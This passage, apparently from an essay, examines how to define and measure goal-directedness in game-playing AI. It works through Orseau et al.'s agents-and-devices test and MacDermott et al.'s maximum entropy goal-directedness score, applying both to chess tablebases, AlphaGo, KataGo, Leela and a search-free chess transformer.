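*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion for a different reason, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. A tablebase's behaviour also shows this lack when a position falls outside the table. A seven-piece table has no entry for a position with nine pieces. The tables also assume that neither side can castle, a move that shifts king and rook together. Erik Pogosyants composed a puzzle in which White castles on the second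 turn and gives checkmate. Because a tablebase has no entry for castling, its solution is a pawn move that takes 33 turns to win.

### Shimi and Ngo on infinite tables

Adam Shimi, who helped draw up the five criteria for definitions of goal-directedness, has argued that a system's goal-directedness should be judged only by its behaviour. People ask whether an AI system has goals because they want to predict whether it will be safe and useful, and both depend on what it does. So if two systems would act alike in every possible situation, they should get the same rating, even if one is a giant lookup table. Shimi still thinks researchers should look inside systems, because in practice that is how they can find out what a system would do.

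One commenter replied that goals may be a cause of behaviour. Even if danger depends only on behaviour, its causes need not be behavioural. Shimi accepted that the argument probably failed but kept the conclusion.

Richard Ngo compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps predict a punch, but a definition of anger in terms of punches would misclassify people who are angry but too tired to fight, and people who are pretending. Ngo didn't see how two generally intelligent systems could always behave alike without thinking in much the same way, unless one of them was an infinite lookup table. He thought such cases too remote to shape everyday concepts, just as an engineer building a rocket doesn't need a concept of length that still works near the speed of light.

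Tablebases exist, so the case of a lookup table is less remote than Ngo suggests. For positions with up to seven pieces, a table and an exhaustive search give the same results by very different means, and a definition of goal-directedness should address both. But tablebases also show how quickly the method becomes impractical. One extra piece multiplies the number of positions by 90, and Lichess says that full eight-piece tables are not expected soon. Ngo was discussing general intelligence, and a table for seven-piece endings gives no reason to expect one for everything a person can do.

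For existing tables, the two views also differ less than they seem to. Shimi's definition covers all situations, and a tablebase behaves nothing like Stockfish over the whole of chess. Someone who had watched both play only endings would have to look inside them to know this, which is why Ngo cares about mechanism.

### The process that built the table

Alternatively, the goal-directed process may be the one that filled the table. It checked every legal move in every position and ranked wins above draws and draws above losses, which looks a lot like a search with an explicit objective. Block's view suggests this answer, since he wants a notion of intelligent behaviour that takes account of the behaviour's origins.

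But the program that built the table calculated both White's fastest win and Black's longest defence, so it was no more trying to win as White than Stockfish is when someone uses it to analyse a finished game. The table favours one side only when a player uses it to choose that side's moves.

How the table was made also makes no difference to predicting its play. If a random process happened to write the same 18.4 terabytes, a program using them would win the same games, and an opponent would have just as much reason to resign. It may be more sensible to attribute the goal to the builder, table and player together, with the planning done years before the game. This keeps the link between the goal and the search, but it means treating parts that never ran at the same time as one system.

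### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's choice of stance into a calculation that compares two hypotheses about a system. If the system is a device, the best description maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "when there is a wall in front, turn right". If it is an agent, the best description gives a utility function and assumes that the system usually picks the best action according to that function, with some rate of error.

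Each hypothesis covers many possible descriptions, and simpler ones get more weight. In the general version, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down has weight 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves it. The next step is to multiply each weight by the probability that the description gives to the actions the system actually took, and add up the results:

D = sum over devices d of 2^−ℓ(d) · P(actions | d)

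A = sum over utility functions u of 2^−ℓ(u) · P(actions | u)

Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D).

A falling stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally short. Orseau and colleagues expect the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to be better described as an agent even without external search, because its weights make a very long list, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short.

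Tests of the idea used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible devices reacted only to the square in front and the last move made. The weights were simpler than 2^−ℓ.

The calculation favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and an agent by about 940 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon. It still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 needed, because simple reactions would hardly ever get it there. It favoured a device when the triangle followed the walls. Random movement fitted both hypotheses badly, with a 92% probability for the device. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another, the calculation favoured an agent only after Orseau and colleagues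 allowed for occasional changes of goal.

### A rough calculation for a tablebase

Orseau and colleagues did not apply their method to tablebases. The calculation below is new and rough, and its only measured figure is the size of the table. It assumes that a program containing the rules of chess, the goal of checkmate and an exhaustive search fits in 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, and that the search takes up a quarter of that.

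| Description of the tablebase player | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Device: the stored table | 147 trillion |
| Device: a program with rules, goal and search | 80,000 |
| Agent: rules and goal only | 60,000 |

The agent description is the shortest because the method defines an agent as something that picks the best action, so the search adds nothing to the description's length. It is 147 trillion bits shorter than the stored table. Although a tablebase does little more than look up entries, it is clearly an agent by this measure.

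But the device hypothesis covers every program that produces the same moves, including the 80,000-bit program. The agent's lead then shrinks to the 20,000 bits of the search. A lead of that size still gives enormous odds, but the size depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for searching games, the lead might be a few dozen bits. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of an interpreter for agents.

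The choice of goal also matters. Their agents pick at random among equally good actions. If the goal is just to win eventually, and an average of four moves per position achieve it, the agent description gives the table's choice a probability of one in four. The description then loses two bits per move, which erases its 20,000-bit lead after 10,000 moves. A goal of winning as fast as possible removes most of the ties and suits a table that counts moves to checkmate. It suits the seven-piece tables less well, because they count moves to the next winning capture or pawn move.

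Counting running time would barely reduce the short program's advantage over the stored table, even though the program would need months to work out what the table gives at once. Orseau and colleagues discuss a "speed prior", which penalises slow programs, but in its usual form each doubling of the running time adds only about one bit. Even 10^21 steps would add about 70 bits to the short program, a negligible amount compared with the table's 147 trillion.

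They also suggest letting the weights depend on the observer's knowledge and computing power, which can reverse the conclusion. If an observer already has the table, the device description requires almost no further information or computation and predicts every move exactly. An observer without it does better to assume that the player wants to win.

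## Weak players and players who try to lose: measuring goal-directedness with numbers

Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent usually picks the best action. That suits a tablebase, but most people who play chess or Go make mistakes all the time. In *Focus* (2020), Adam Shimi argues that people confuse goal-directedness with competence. It makes sense to describe AlphaGo as trying to win, because it nearly always wins. It consistently loses to AlphaZero, which is stronger, but it would be strange to say it has stopped trying. Shimi thinks the same of a bad Go player, who usually loses but seems just as set on winning as a good one.

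Shimi's proposed measure, called focus, is meant to distinguish weak players from players who try to lose. It compares a system with all the policies that reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce on the way to a given goal, such as winning at Go. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Policies from halfway through training are included, so the comparison covers weak players as well as strong ones. The closer a system's choices are to some policy in this set, the more focused it is on the goal.

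It is hard to say how much training a policy needs before it belongs in the collection. If no training is required, every policy belongs, because training could have started from it. Shimi suggested requiring training to cover every situation at least once, but a commenter pointed out that a Go program that had visited every position would already be extremely strong. Shimi dropped the condition and had no replacement.

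Another commenter on the post separated skill, or how well a planner searches, from effort, or how long it spends searching. Both are visible in an engine with readable code. Stockfish with a thousandth of a second per move is a skilled player making almost no effort. From the moves alone, it might look the same as a worse program that had been searching for an hour.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

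*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses Dennett's intentional stance to define a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system has high MEG for a utility function if we can predict its actions much better by assuming that it pursues that function than by assuming that it acts at random.

The calculation needs a model of what a system with that utility function would do at each level of skill. For every average utility that some policy can achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way. This is the policy with maximum entropy, where entropy measures how unpredictable the choices are. The model for a player who wins 80% of the time also wins 80% of the time, and it assumes nothing else about how the player chooses. For a single decision, these models all have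 the same form. Each gives an action a probability proportional to

exp(β · U),

where U is the action's expected utility. At β = 0 the model acts at random, a large β makes it nearly always pick the best action, and a negative β makes it prefer bad ones.

If M is the set of all these models, the score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over m in M of E_π [ Σ ( ln m(a) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here a is the action the system takes at a decision, m(a) is the probability the model gave that action, and n is the number of actions available. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system acts. The first logarithm increases with the probability the model gave the action, and the second is the score for random guessing. The result is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

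MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is never negative, and that it is 0 if a system acts at random or if its actions have no causal influence on the utility. The score can't exceed the sum of ln n over all decisions, and a system reaches this maximum if it follows a uniquely best or uniquely worst policy. They also prove that replacing the utility function U with aU + b doesn't change the score unless a is 0, so it doesn't matter whether a win counts as 1 or as 100.

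The utility function is often unknown. MEG then takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend only on a chosen fact like the result of the game.

### One position with 20 legal moves

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on small grids, but it is easy to apply to a single chess position. Suppose a player has 20 legal moves, each with utility 1 if it wins and 0 if it doesn't.

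Suppose only one of 20 legal moves wins, and the player finds it with probability 0.8. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8 and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among the other 19, or about 0.0105 each. Its average logarithm is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.0105 = −1.09. Random guessing averages ln(1/20) = −3.00, so the player scores the difference, 1.91 nats.

More generally, if a share w of the legal moves wins and the player picks a winning move with probability q, then

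MEG = q · ln(q/w) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − w)).

| Player | 1 of 20 moves wins | 10 of 20 win | 19 of 20 win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks a winning move | 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Picks a winning move with probability 0.8 | 1.91 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Picks at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never picks a winning move | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.00 |

The same perfect player scores 3.00 in one position and 0.05 in another. This is reasonable if MEG measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. A player is unlikely to find the only winning move by luck, but playing one of 19 winning moves is almost no evidence that the player is trying to win. A low score may therefore be due to an easy position or an indifferent player.

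If all 20 moves win, or none does, every player scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related worry about a mouse in a grid with no cheese. All its strategies are equally good, so they think a behavioural definition makes the mouse goal-directed towards cheese whatever it does. They also doubt whether the causal-influence condition covers a mouse whose every path ends in a black hole. The formula gives 0 in both cases, because when every policy has the same average utility, the only model in M is the random one, which can't beat random guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in these cases, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. That is true, but harmless as long as 0 means "no evidence".

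Weak players are a bigger problem. A beginner who finds the only winning move 10% of the time, twice as often as chance, scores 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 scored by a player who never plays it. MEG doesn't require perfect play, because the models in M cover every level of skill, but among players who do better than chance, the score still rises with skill.

For a known utility function, the score depends only on how well the player performs. The algorithm in the paper adjusts β until the model's average utility equals the system's, so two players with the same average utility always get the same score, even if one is a beginner trying as hard as possible and the other is a grandmaster deliberately playing at the beginner's level. MEG therefore doesn't solve Shimi's problem. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a measure by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what a system is able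 to do and then measures how much of that ability it uses.

The unknown-utility version of MEG can help when a player has a goal other than winning. Suppose one of the 20 moves wins, one draws and 18 lose, and a cautious player always takes the draw. If a draw is worth ½, the player scores only 0.75. If the utility can be any function of the result, the best-fitting function ranks draws first, and the score rises to 3.00. Similarly, a beginner who captures a piece whenever possible might score low for winning and high for collecting pieces.

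### Losing on purpose

The players in the bottom row of the table avoid winning, and the formula scores them as highly as players who seek it to the same degree. This is because U and aU + b get the same score, even when a is negative, so winning and not winning count as the same goal under MEG.

One such player is WorstFish, a program on Lichess that uses Stockfish 14 to evaluate every legal move and then plays the worst one. Visitors try to lose to it. In a position with 19 winning moves and one losing move, WorstFish would play the losing move and score 3.00 for the utility function that rewards winning.

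MacDermott and colleagues discuss this in a footnote. They say the unsigned score fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that a result is an accident, and WorstFish certainly doesn't lose by accident. For anyone who prefers to treat losing on purpose as negative, they suggest multiplying the score by the sign of

E_π[U] − E_random[U],

which is negative if the system does worse than random play. WorstFish then scores −3.00. The signed version also gives −0.14 to the player who picks a winning move with probability 0.8 when 19 of 20 moves win, because random play would win 95% of the time. That player may just be bad at chess. For example, a beginner might fall for a tempting capture that a random mover would usually miss. So the sign tells us that the player does worse than chance, but leaves open whether the player means to.

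### Long games and small mistakes

The maximum score is a sum over decisions, so it grows with the length of the game. Suppose a game consists of ten successive positions, each with one winning move out of 20, and a single mistake makes winning impossible. A player who always finds the winning move scores about 30 nats, ten times as much as in a single position. Scores from games of different lengths therefore aren't directly comparable.

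Mistakes also matter much more in a long game. A player who finds each winning move with probability 0.8 wins only 11% of these games and scores 2.9, less than a tenth of the maximum. If we score the ten positions separately and add up the results, the same player gets 19.1. Both scores are correct, but the first measures winning the game and the second measures finding the best move each time. For a weak player, the second is probably closer to what Shimi had in mind.

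MacDermott and colleagues found a similar drop in their experiments. They used a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping on a cliff along the top edge. Wind sometimes blows the agent an extra square upward. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. The best policy scored 37.8 for goal-directedness with respect to this utility function. A policy that moved at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4, and one that did so half the time scored 0.20.

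A second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four, and measured the best policy's goal-directedness each time. The score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. Using a small neural network to find the utility function that best explained the same policies kept the scores between 32 and 36. With a large goal, the best policy still headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares explained it better than the true one did.

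For the one-square goal, the search reached 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true utility function. The search can get stuck before it finds the best function, so its result is only a lower bound.

### Solved endings and engine estimates

Calculating MEG for a whole game of chess means working backward from the end of the game through every position that can arise. *John's Chess Playground*, a website with research on chess, puts the number of legal positions at about 4.8 × 10^44. Working through them at a trillion positions a second would take about 10^25 years. Recording a player's games doesn't help much, because it replaces only the average over the player's actions, and the expected utility of every move still has to be calculated for the models.

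Tablebases make the calculation possible for single endgame moves because they give the exact result of each one. Haworth's *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* used them to place players on a scale of competence, c. In this model, the probability that a winning player moves to a position d moves from the win is proportional to d^(−c). If one move leaves 10 moves to go and another leaves 20, the player is equally likely to choose either at c = 0, and about a million times more likely to choose the shorter route at c = 20. A player with a negative c prefers the longer route. The parameter c works much like β in MEG.

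Haworth applied the scale to a famous bet. In 1978 Ken Thompson gave his chess engine BELLE a table for the ending of king and queen against king and rook, and bet $100 that nobody could beat it with the queen. The grandmaster Walter Browne tried twice, from positions that take 31 moves to win with perfect play, and had 50 moves to do it. In the first game he wasted 27 moves and BELLE claimed a draw. In the second he wasted 19, the most the limit allowed, and won on the fiftieth move. The estimates of c for the two games were very similar, so his moves show a player of about the same skill trying to win both times. A measure based only on results would count the first game as a complete failure and the second as a complete success.

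Outside the endgame, the obvious substitute for a tablebase is an engine's evaluation. *Performance and Prediction* (Haworth, Regan and Di Fatta, 2010) extended the scale to ordinary positions using two engines that searched ten moves deep. Average competence rose steadily from 1.07 for players rated about 2100, who are strong amateurs, to 1.32 for those rated about 2700, among the best in the world. Engine evaluations can therefore rank players sensibly even though they are imperfect.

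But the scores depend on the engine used to calculate them. Haworth and colleagues point out that evaluations differ between engines and change with search depth, and that when a player is right and the engine is wrong, the engine scores the player's move as a mistake. In Plaskett's Puzzle, for example, a player who found the correct first move would seem to be avoiding the win until Stockfish had searched deeply enough to rate the move highly. Using Stockfish to judge whether Stockfish is trying to win is even worse, because it nearly always plays the move it rates highest.

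Engine ratings can also differ between moves that lead to the same result. Suppose a player has three legal moves, of which two win and one draws, and always plays the first winning move. If the utility function depends only on the result, the player's MEG is 0.41 nats. If the utility function is the engine's rating, and the engine rates the two winning moves at +12 and +9 pawns, the player's MEG is 1.10 nats. Rescaling a utility function doesn't change MEG, but switching from results to engine ratings is more than a rescaling.

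### Which opponent?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that MEG can't account for opponents. In its models, a single agent acts in an environment that behaves randomly, and nobody else's decisions affect the agent's utility. Their example is again the two mice racing for one piece of cheese.

This is less of a problem in chess. If we fix how the opponent will play, the opponent becomes part of the environment, and the formula works as before, however much the opponent's moves affect the utility. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that, in general, once both players' policies are fixed, a game produces probabilities in the same way as a one-player problem.

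But the score then depends on which opponent we choose. If only one of 20 moves beats a perfect opponent, a player who always finds it scores 3.00. Against a weak opponent, ten of the moves might win, and the same player would score 0.69. In Shimi's more extreme example, if AlphaGo loses every game to AlphaZero, it does no better than a random player, and its score for winning is practically 0. Against a human, its score would be very high.

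One could avoid this by assuming perfect play from the opponent, as a tablebase does. AlphaGo would then get credit for every good move it made before its position became lost. After that, every move would have the same value, so AlphaGo would score 0 even if it was setting traps. Setting traps in a lost position is one of the clearest signs that a player is still trying to win, and it makes sense only against an opponent who might fall for them.

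WorstFish has a similar difficulty. Stockfish rates each move on the assumption that both sides will then try to win, but WorstFish and its opponents are trying to lose. One of its Lichess games ended in stalemate, which is a draw.

### Narrow goals and broad goals

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that they see no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with an extra condition, for example, to distinguish winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin.

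The formula can distinguish the goal of winning from the goal of winning as fast as possible if the two goals lead to different choices of moves. Suppose four of 20 moves win and one of these wins fastest. A player who picks at random among the four scores 1.61 for winning and 0.23 for winning as fast as possible. A player who always picks the fastest win also scores 1.61 for winning, but 3.00 for winning as fast as possible. If only one move wins, both goals get the same score and nobody could tell them apart from that position. The same question applies to Go programs, which might aim to win or to win by a large margin.

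However, MEG favours narrow goals. The player who always picks the fastest win also scores 3.00 for the goal of playing exactly that move, a trivial goal of the kind Shah warned about. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every system with fixed responses gets the maximum score for the goal of taking its own actions, and they recommend utility functions that depend on something other than those actions. In chess, the result of the game is a good choice, but the position after the move is a bad one because it reveals which move was played.

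Focus has the opposite bias, because in any one environment a broader goal gets at least as much focus as a narrower one. A commenter on Shimi's post gave the example of a system whose only goal is to fetch bananas, which would also count as fully focused on "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". The commenter suggested testing it in a place with no bananas and a chessboard on which it can give checkmate in one move. Shimi wasn't convinced, because the bias would remain within each environment, and preferred to give trivial goals less weight. But the test would still expose this system, which would ignore the board. MEG needs the same kind of test for narrow goals, using positions where the fastest win and the other wins lead to different choices.

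### Can the score be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They think a score describes how well a system fits a model someone chose for it, not a property of the system itself. Abel, Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). To say whether a thermostat is an agent, someone must first decide where the thermostat ends, which variables describe it, which goals count as meaningful and what counts as adapting. Abel and colleagues call these choices a reference frame and regard them as arbitrary.

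The chess example needs such choices too. Someone has to choose the legal moves as the options, the result as the utility, and a particular opponent, and decide whether the player includes its tablebase. Once they have chosen, anyone who does the calculation will get a score of 1.91 for a player who finds the only winning move with probability 0.8. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends MEG on the grounds that it makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated goals. The paper adds that a high score means the behaviour is close to maximising some utility function, which need not be the system's own.

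Rajcic and Søgaard are right that goal-directedness can't be scored without a frame, but one frame can still be better than another. In chess, the rules define winning, and few people would prefer a utility function that rewards one particular sequence of moves over one that rewards winning. No such rules define a mouse's goals, so the objection is stronger there.

The frame also has to include the positions in which we observe the player. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two systems that differ only in their first action can get completely different scores, because that action can lead them into different situations. In chess, two players might differ only in their favourite opening, which leads one to quiet positions where most moves are equally good and the other to sharp positions with a single good move. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that it may help to change the situation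 deliberately and check whether the same goal still predicts what the system does. They also think that understanding the algorithm a network has learned might identify its goal in a way that remains accurate in new situations.

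## Programs that are already winning: AlphaGo, KataGo, Leela and a chess transformer

In a close game, a program whose goal is to win and one whose goal is to win by a lot usually play the same moves, because both need every advantage they can get. Once a program is far ahead, it no longer needs every move to secure the win, so the moves it chooses can reveal which of several similar goals it has.

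### AlphaGo gives points away

At the end of a game of Go, each player gets a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. The second player also gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, so a game can't end in a tie and the smallest possible win is half a point.

When AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, it made moves that gave up points for no visible reason. Irpan (2016), in a blog post written during the match, notes that commentators found this strange and explains that a game program optimizes only its chance of winning. In the second game, commentators called one such move a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance to recover, but AlphaGo won. The professional player An Younggil suggested that a slack move from AlphaGo might be better read as a declaration of victory.

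All five games ended in a resignation, so no final scores show how far AlphaGo would let a lead shrink. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, who said that AlphaGo takes "the most certain path to victory" and ignores the margin. A program that puts no value on points can win by half a point in a game that was never close, so the margin doesn't show that AlphaGo "barely beat" Ke.

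The commentators had taken Dennett's intentional stance but assumed a slightly wrong goal. Their guess was reasonable, because a bigger lead protects human players against later mistakes.

Suppose a program can choose between two moves. Move A wins by half a point with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses by half a point. Move B wins by 20 points with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses by 20. A program whose only goal is to win plays A. The average margin is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.49 points for A and 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 18 points for B, so a program whose goal is to maximize its average margin plays B. If B's chance of winning rises to 0.995, both programs play B and an observer can't tell them apart. The two goals lead to different moves only when the move most likely to win isn't the one with the highest average margin.

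Even then, a program that always plays A gets the maximum MEG of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats for both goals, unless the score is signed.

Hassabis's explanation covers moves like A, which give up points for safety. AlphaGo may also have given up points for no benefit. If ten moves each win with probability 0.999, a program that ranks moves only by win probability will not favor the one that keeps the most territory.

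### KataGo's interest in points

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and was the strongest one publicly available when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed how to beat it. Its search also puts some value on the margin. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains that this makes KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player gets free moves at the start. The search maximises the average of

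u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b).

Here x is the final margin, sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, normally 19, and x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search. The constant c sets the weight of points, and Wu lowered it from 0.5 to 0.4 after the first two days of a 19-day training run. The arctan curve is steepest at x₀ and flattens on either side, so KataGo gains from collecting likely points near the margin it expects but gains little from gambling on a huge one. With c = 0.4, one extra point near x₀ is worth about two-thirds of a percentage point in the chance of winning.

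If KataGo's expected winning margin is ten points, the formula gives 0.86 for move A and 1.00 for move B, so it plays B. But it would switch to A if B were risky enough. The table fixes A's chance of winning at 99% and shows how high B's chance must be for programs with different goals to choose B.

| Goal | Plays B if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|
| Win | 99% |
| Win, but take more points if the extra risk is under 0.01% | 98.99% |
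| KataGo's mixture, c = 0.4 | about 89% |
| As many points as possible | about 51% |

Varying B's risk and noting when the program switches would show how much safety it gives up for extra points. That would easily distinguish KataGo from AlphaGo, but not the goals in the top two rows, because no program estimates its chances to within a hundredth of a percentage point. The goal in the second row comes from a forum thread, *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, in which a user wanted AlphaGo to finish its games in a more human way. The user added that the extra points might also protect against the program's blind spots, which would give even a program whose only goal is winning a reason to collect them.

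KataGo's exchange rate also shifts during a game because x₀ is reset before every search. If KataGo expected an even game instead of a ten-point win, it would need about a 91% chance to play B. An observer could fit a single utility function over final margins that comes close to describing its choices, but none would match them exactly, even though the rule is easy to find in the code.

A program that maximises only its chance of winning also has trouble when it is far behind, because every move seems to give it about the same low chance. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) trained a program to target high scores on a small 9×9 board. It reached superhuman strength, made fewer wasteful moves and could play with a handicap.

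### Leela takes its time

A chess program can win quickly or slowly, even though chess has no points to collect. Lecture notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) describe a position in which White has a king on d6 and a queen, and Black has only a king on e8. White can give checkmate at once, and all but one of White's other moves also win. If White's king moves to e6, Black's king moves to d8, and both kings then move back, White has played two winning moves but the position is the same as before. An alpha-beta search that gives every won position the same value can repeat these moves indefinitely.

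Leela Chess Zero was notorious for similar behaviour, which chess fans called "trolling". In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, a user complained that Leela played simple won endings aimlessly, even with tablebases. Another replied that Leela could win these endings but shuffled its pieces until it was close to the fifty-move limit. A commenter in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* thought this hardly matters in a tournament with little time to think.

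In May 2020, Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced support for a "moves left head", an extra output of the network that predicts how much longer the game will last. Haque et al. (2021) describe it as one of several additions to AlphaZero's design. During the search, Leela can add a small bonus to the value of moves that shorten a won game or lengthen a lost one. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the bonus for a shorter win is roughly

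min(0.03, s · d) · (1.65·|Q| − 0.65·Q²),

where d is the number of moves saved, s is a slope that the user sets, and Q is the average estimated result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The bonus applies only if Q is above 0.80 or below −0.80. For one final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Leela Chess Zero lists a slope of 0.0027. When Q is close to 1, a move that saves ten moves then gets a bonus of about 0.027, and saving more than eleven adds nothing. This is enough to decide between two nearly certain wins, but too little to make Leela exchange a safe win for a doubtful one.

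In the thread *Lc0 Game Length*, the forum user Brian Richardson wrote that the addition doesn't seem to make Leela stronger but does tend to reduce the trolling. This is one user's impression, but it is what we would expect if the bonus changed only which wins Leela prefers. We could not detect that change from game results alone.

KataGo and Leela are useful for testing methods for identifying goals because their developers changed a known term in the objective and left the search in place. A researcher could give an observer unlabelled games played by Leela with and without the bonus for faster wins, and ask which version had the bonus.

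Reading the code may not always be enough to answer that question. The 2020 announcement also proposed using the bonus when generating training games, to try to teach the network to avoid shuffling even if the search didn't use the prediction. If that worked, the network's weights would encode a preference that was originally written in the code.

### A transformer trained on Stockfish's scores

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested whether a network could imitate the results of Stockfish's search without doing any external search itself. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 0.05 seconds. This produced 15.3 billion scores, each a percentage chance of winning, and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the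 type of network behind most language models, to predict the score from the position and the move. The largest had 270 million parameters.

A short program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted score. The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search (95.6%). Memorisation can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

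In fast games on Lichess, the chess transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans, but only 2299 against other programs. Stockfish was rated 2713 against programs when given the time limit used for the training data. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report that the transformer drops closer to amateur level when the pieces start on shuffled squares.

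These results are from 2024, and stronger networks of this kind now exist. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, beat theirs at a similar size with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a later Leela network whose policy network alone plays at grandmaster level. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses the newer Stockfish 17 to train another transformer that plays without search.

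The 2024 network only predicts win percentages. It plays to win because a line of code picks the move with the highest percentage. If that line picked the lowest, the same network would play to lose. This is close to Carlsmith's goal slot. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that directly outputs the move Stockfish would choose. That version has no such line, so any preference for winning would have to be in the weights.

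### Why the transformer wandered

Ruoss and colleagues noticed "indecisiveness in the face of overwhelming victory". In a game against a human rated 2145, their smallest network could force checkmate in three turns, starting with a knight check. It gave a different knight check instead, which allowed checkmate in five. On the next turn it might have switched to yet another mating line, since it has no record of its earlier moves. Sometimes it kept switching until it drew or even lost a game it should have won.

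Much of the problem came from the training data. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of turns instead of a score in pawns, and Ruoss and colleagues labelled all such moves 100%. They also sorted the percentages into 128 equal bins. The top bin starts at 99.2%, which by their formula is an advantage of about 13 pawns. Immediate checkmate and a 14-pawn advantage therefore got the same label, and the training didn't reward the network for telling them apart.

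They fixed this by using Stockfish. If the network's top five moves all had predicted scores above 99%, and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. This works, but it doesn't show what the network was missing, because Stockfish both searches ahead and distinguishes fast checkmates from slow ones.

The transformer may have a goal of winning even though it wanders. Without that goal, it should also play aimlessly when only one move wins, and its puzzle results suggest that it doesn't. A cleaner test would use tablebases to collect thousands of endings with exactly one winning move. If the transformer nearly always found that move but wandered when several moves won, the wandering would come from indifference among wins.

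Indifference to how long a win takes makes sense for a player that never makes mistakes. For Stockfish, a forced checkmate in five is as good as one in three. The transformer is weaker than Stockfish but learned to predict Stockfish's win percentages, so it overestimates its own chances. If it had a 1% risk of throwing away the win on each turn, it would win 97% of the time when it needed three turns and only 61% when it needed 50. A player that wanted only to win, and accounted for its error rate, would therefore try to win quickly.

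People may rarely see this weakness because they tend to resign in hopeless positions, while programs play on and give the transformer time to go wrong. Ruoss and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the gap between the two ratings. They also suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

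A lack of memory is another possible cause, since a program that stored its plan could stick to it even with no preference among wins. But a tablebase that counts moves to checkmate doesn't need memory to avoid wandering, because each move brings checkmate closer. Leela shuffled even though its network receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one. Access to past positions is evidently not enough to prevent shuffling, though it isn't the same as storing a plan.

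Retraining the transformer in two ways would help separate the explanations. The first version would get the same input, but its labels would fall slightly with each extra turn before checkmate, and its bins would be narrow enough to preserve the difference. If this version stopped wandering, indifference was the cause and memory was unnecessary. The second version would keep the old labels but get a record of its recent moves. If this version began to finish the plans it started, even slow ones, memory was enough to make up for the indifference.

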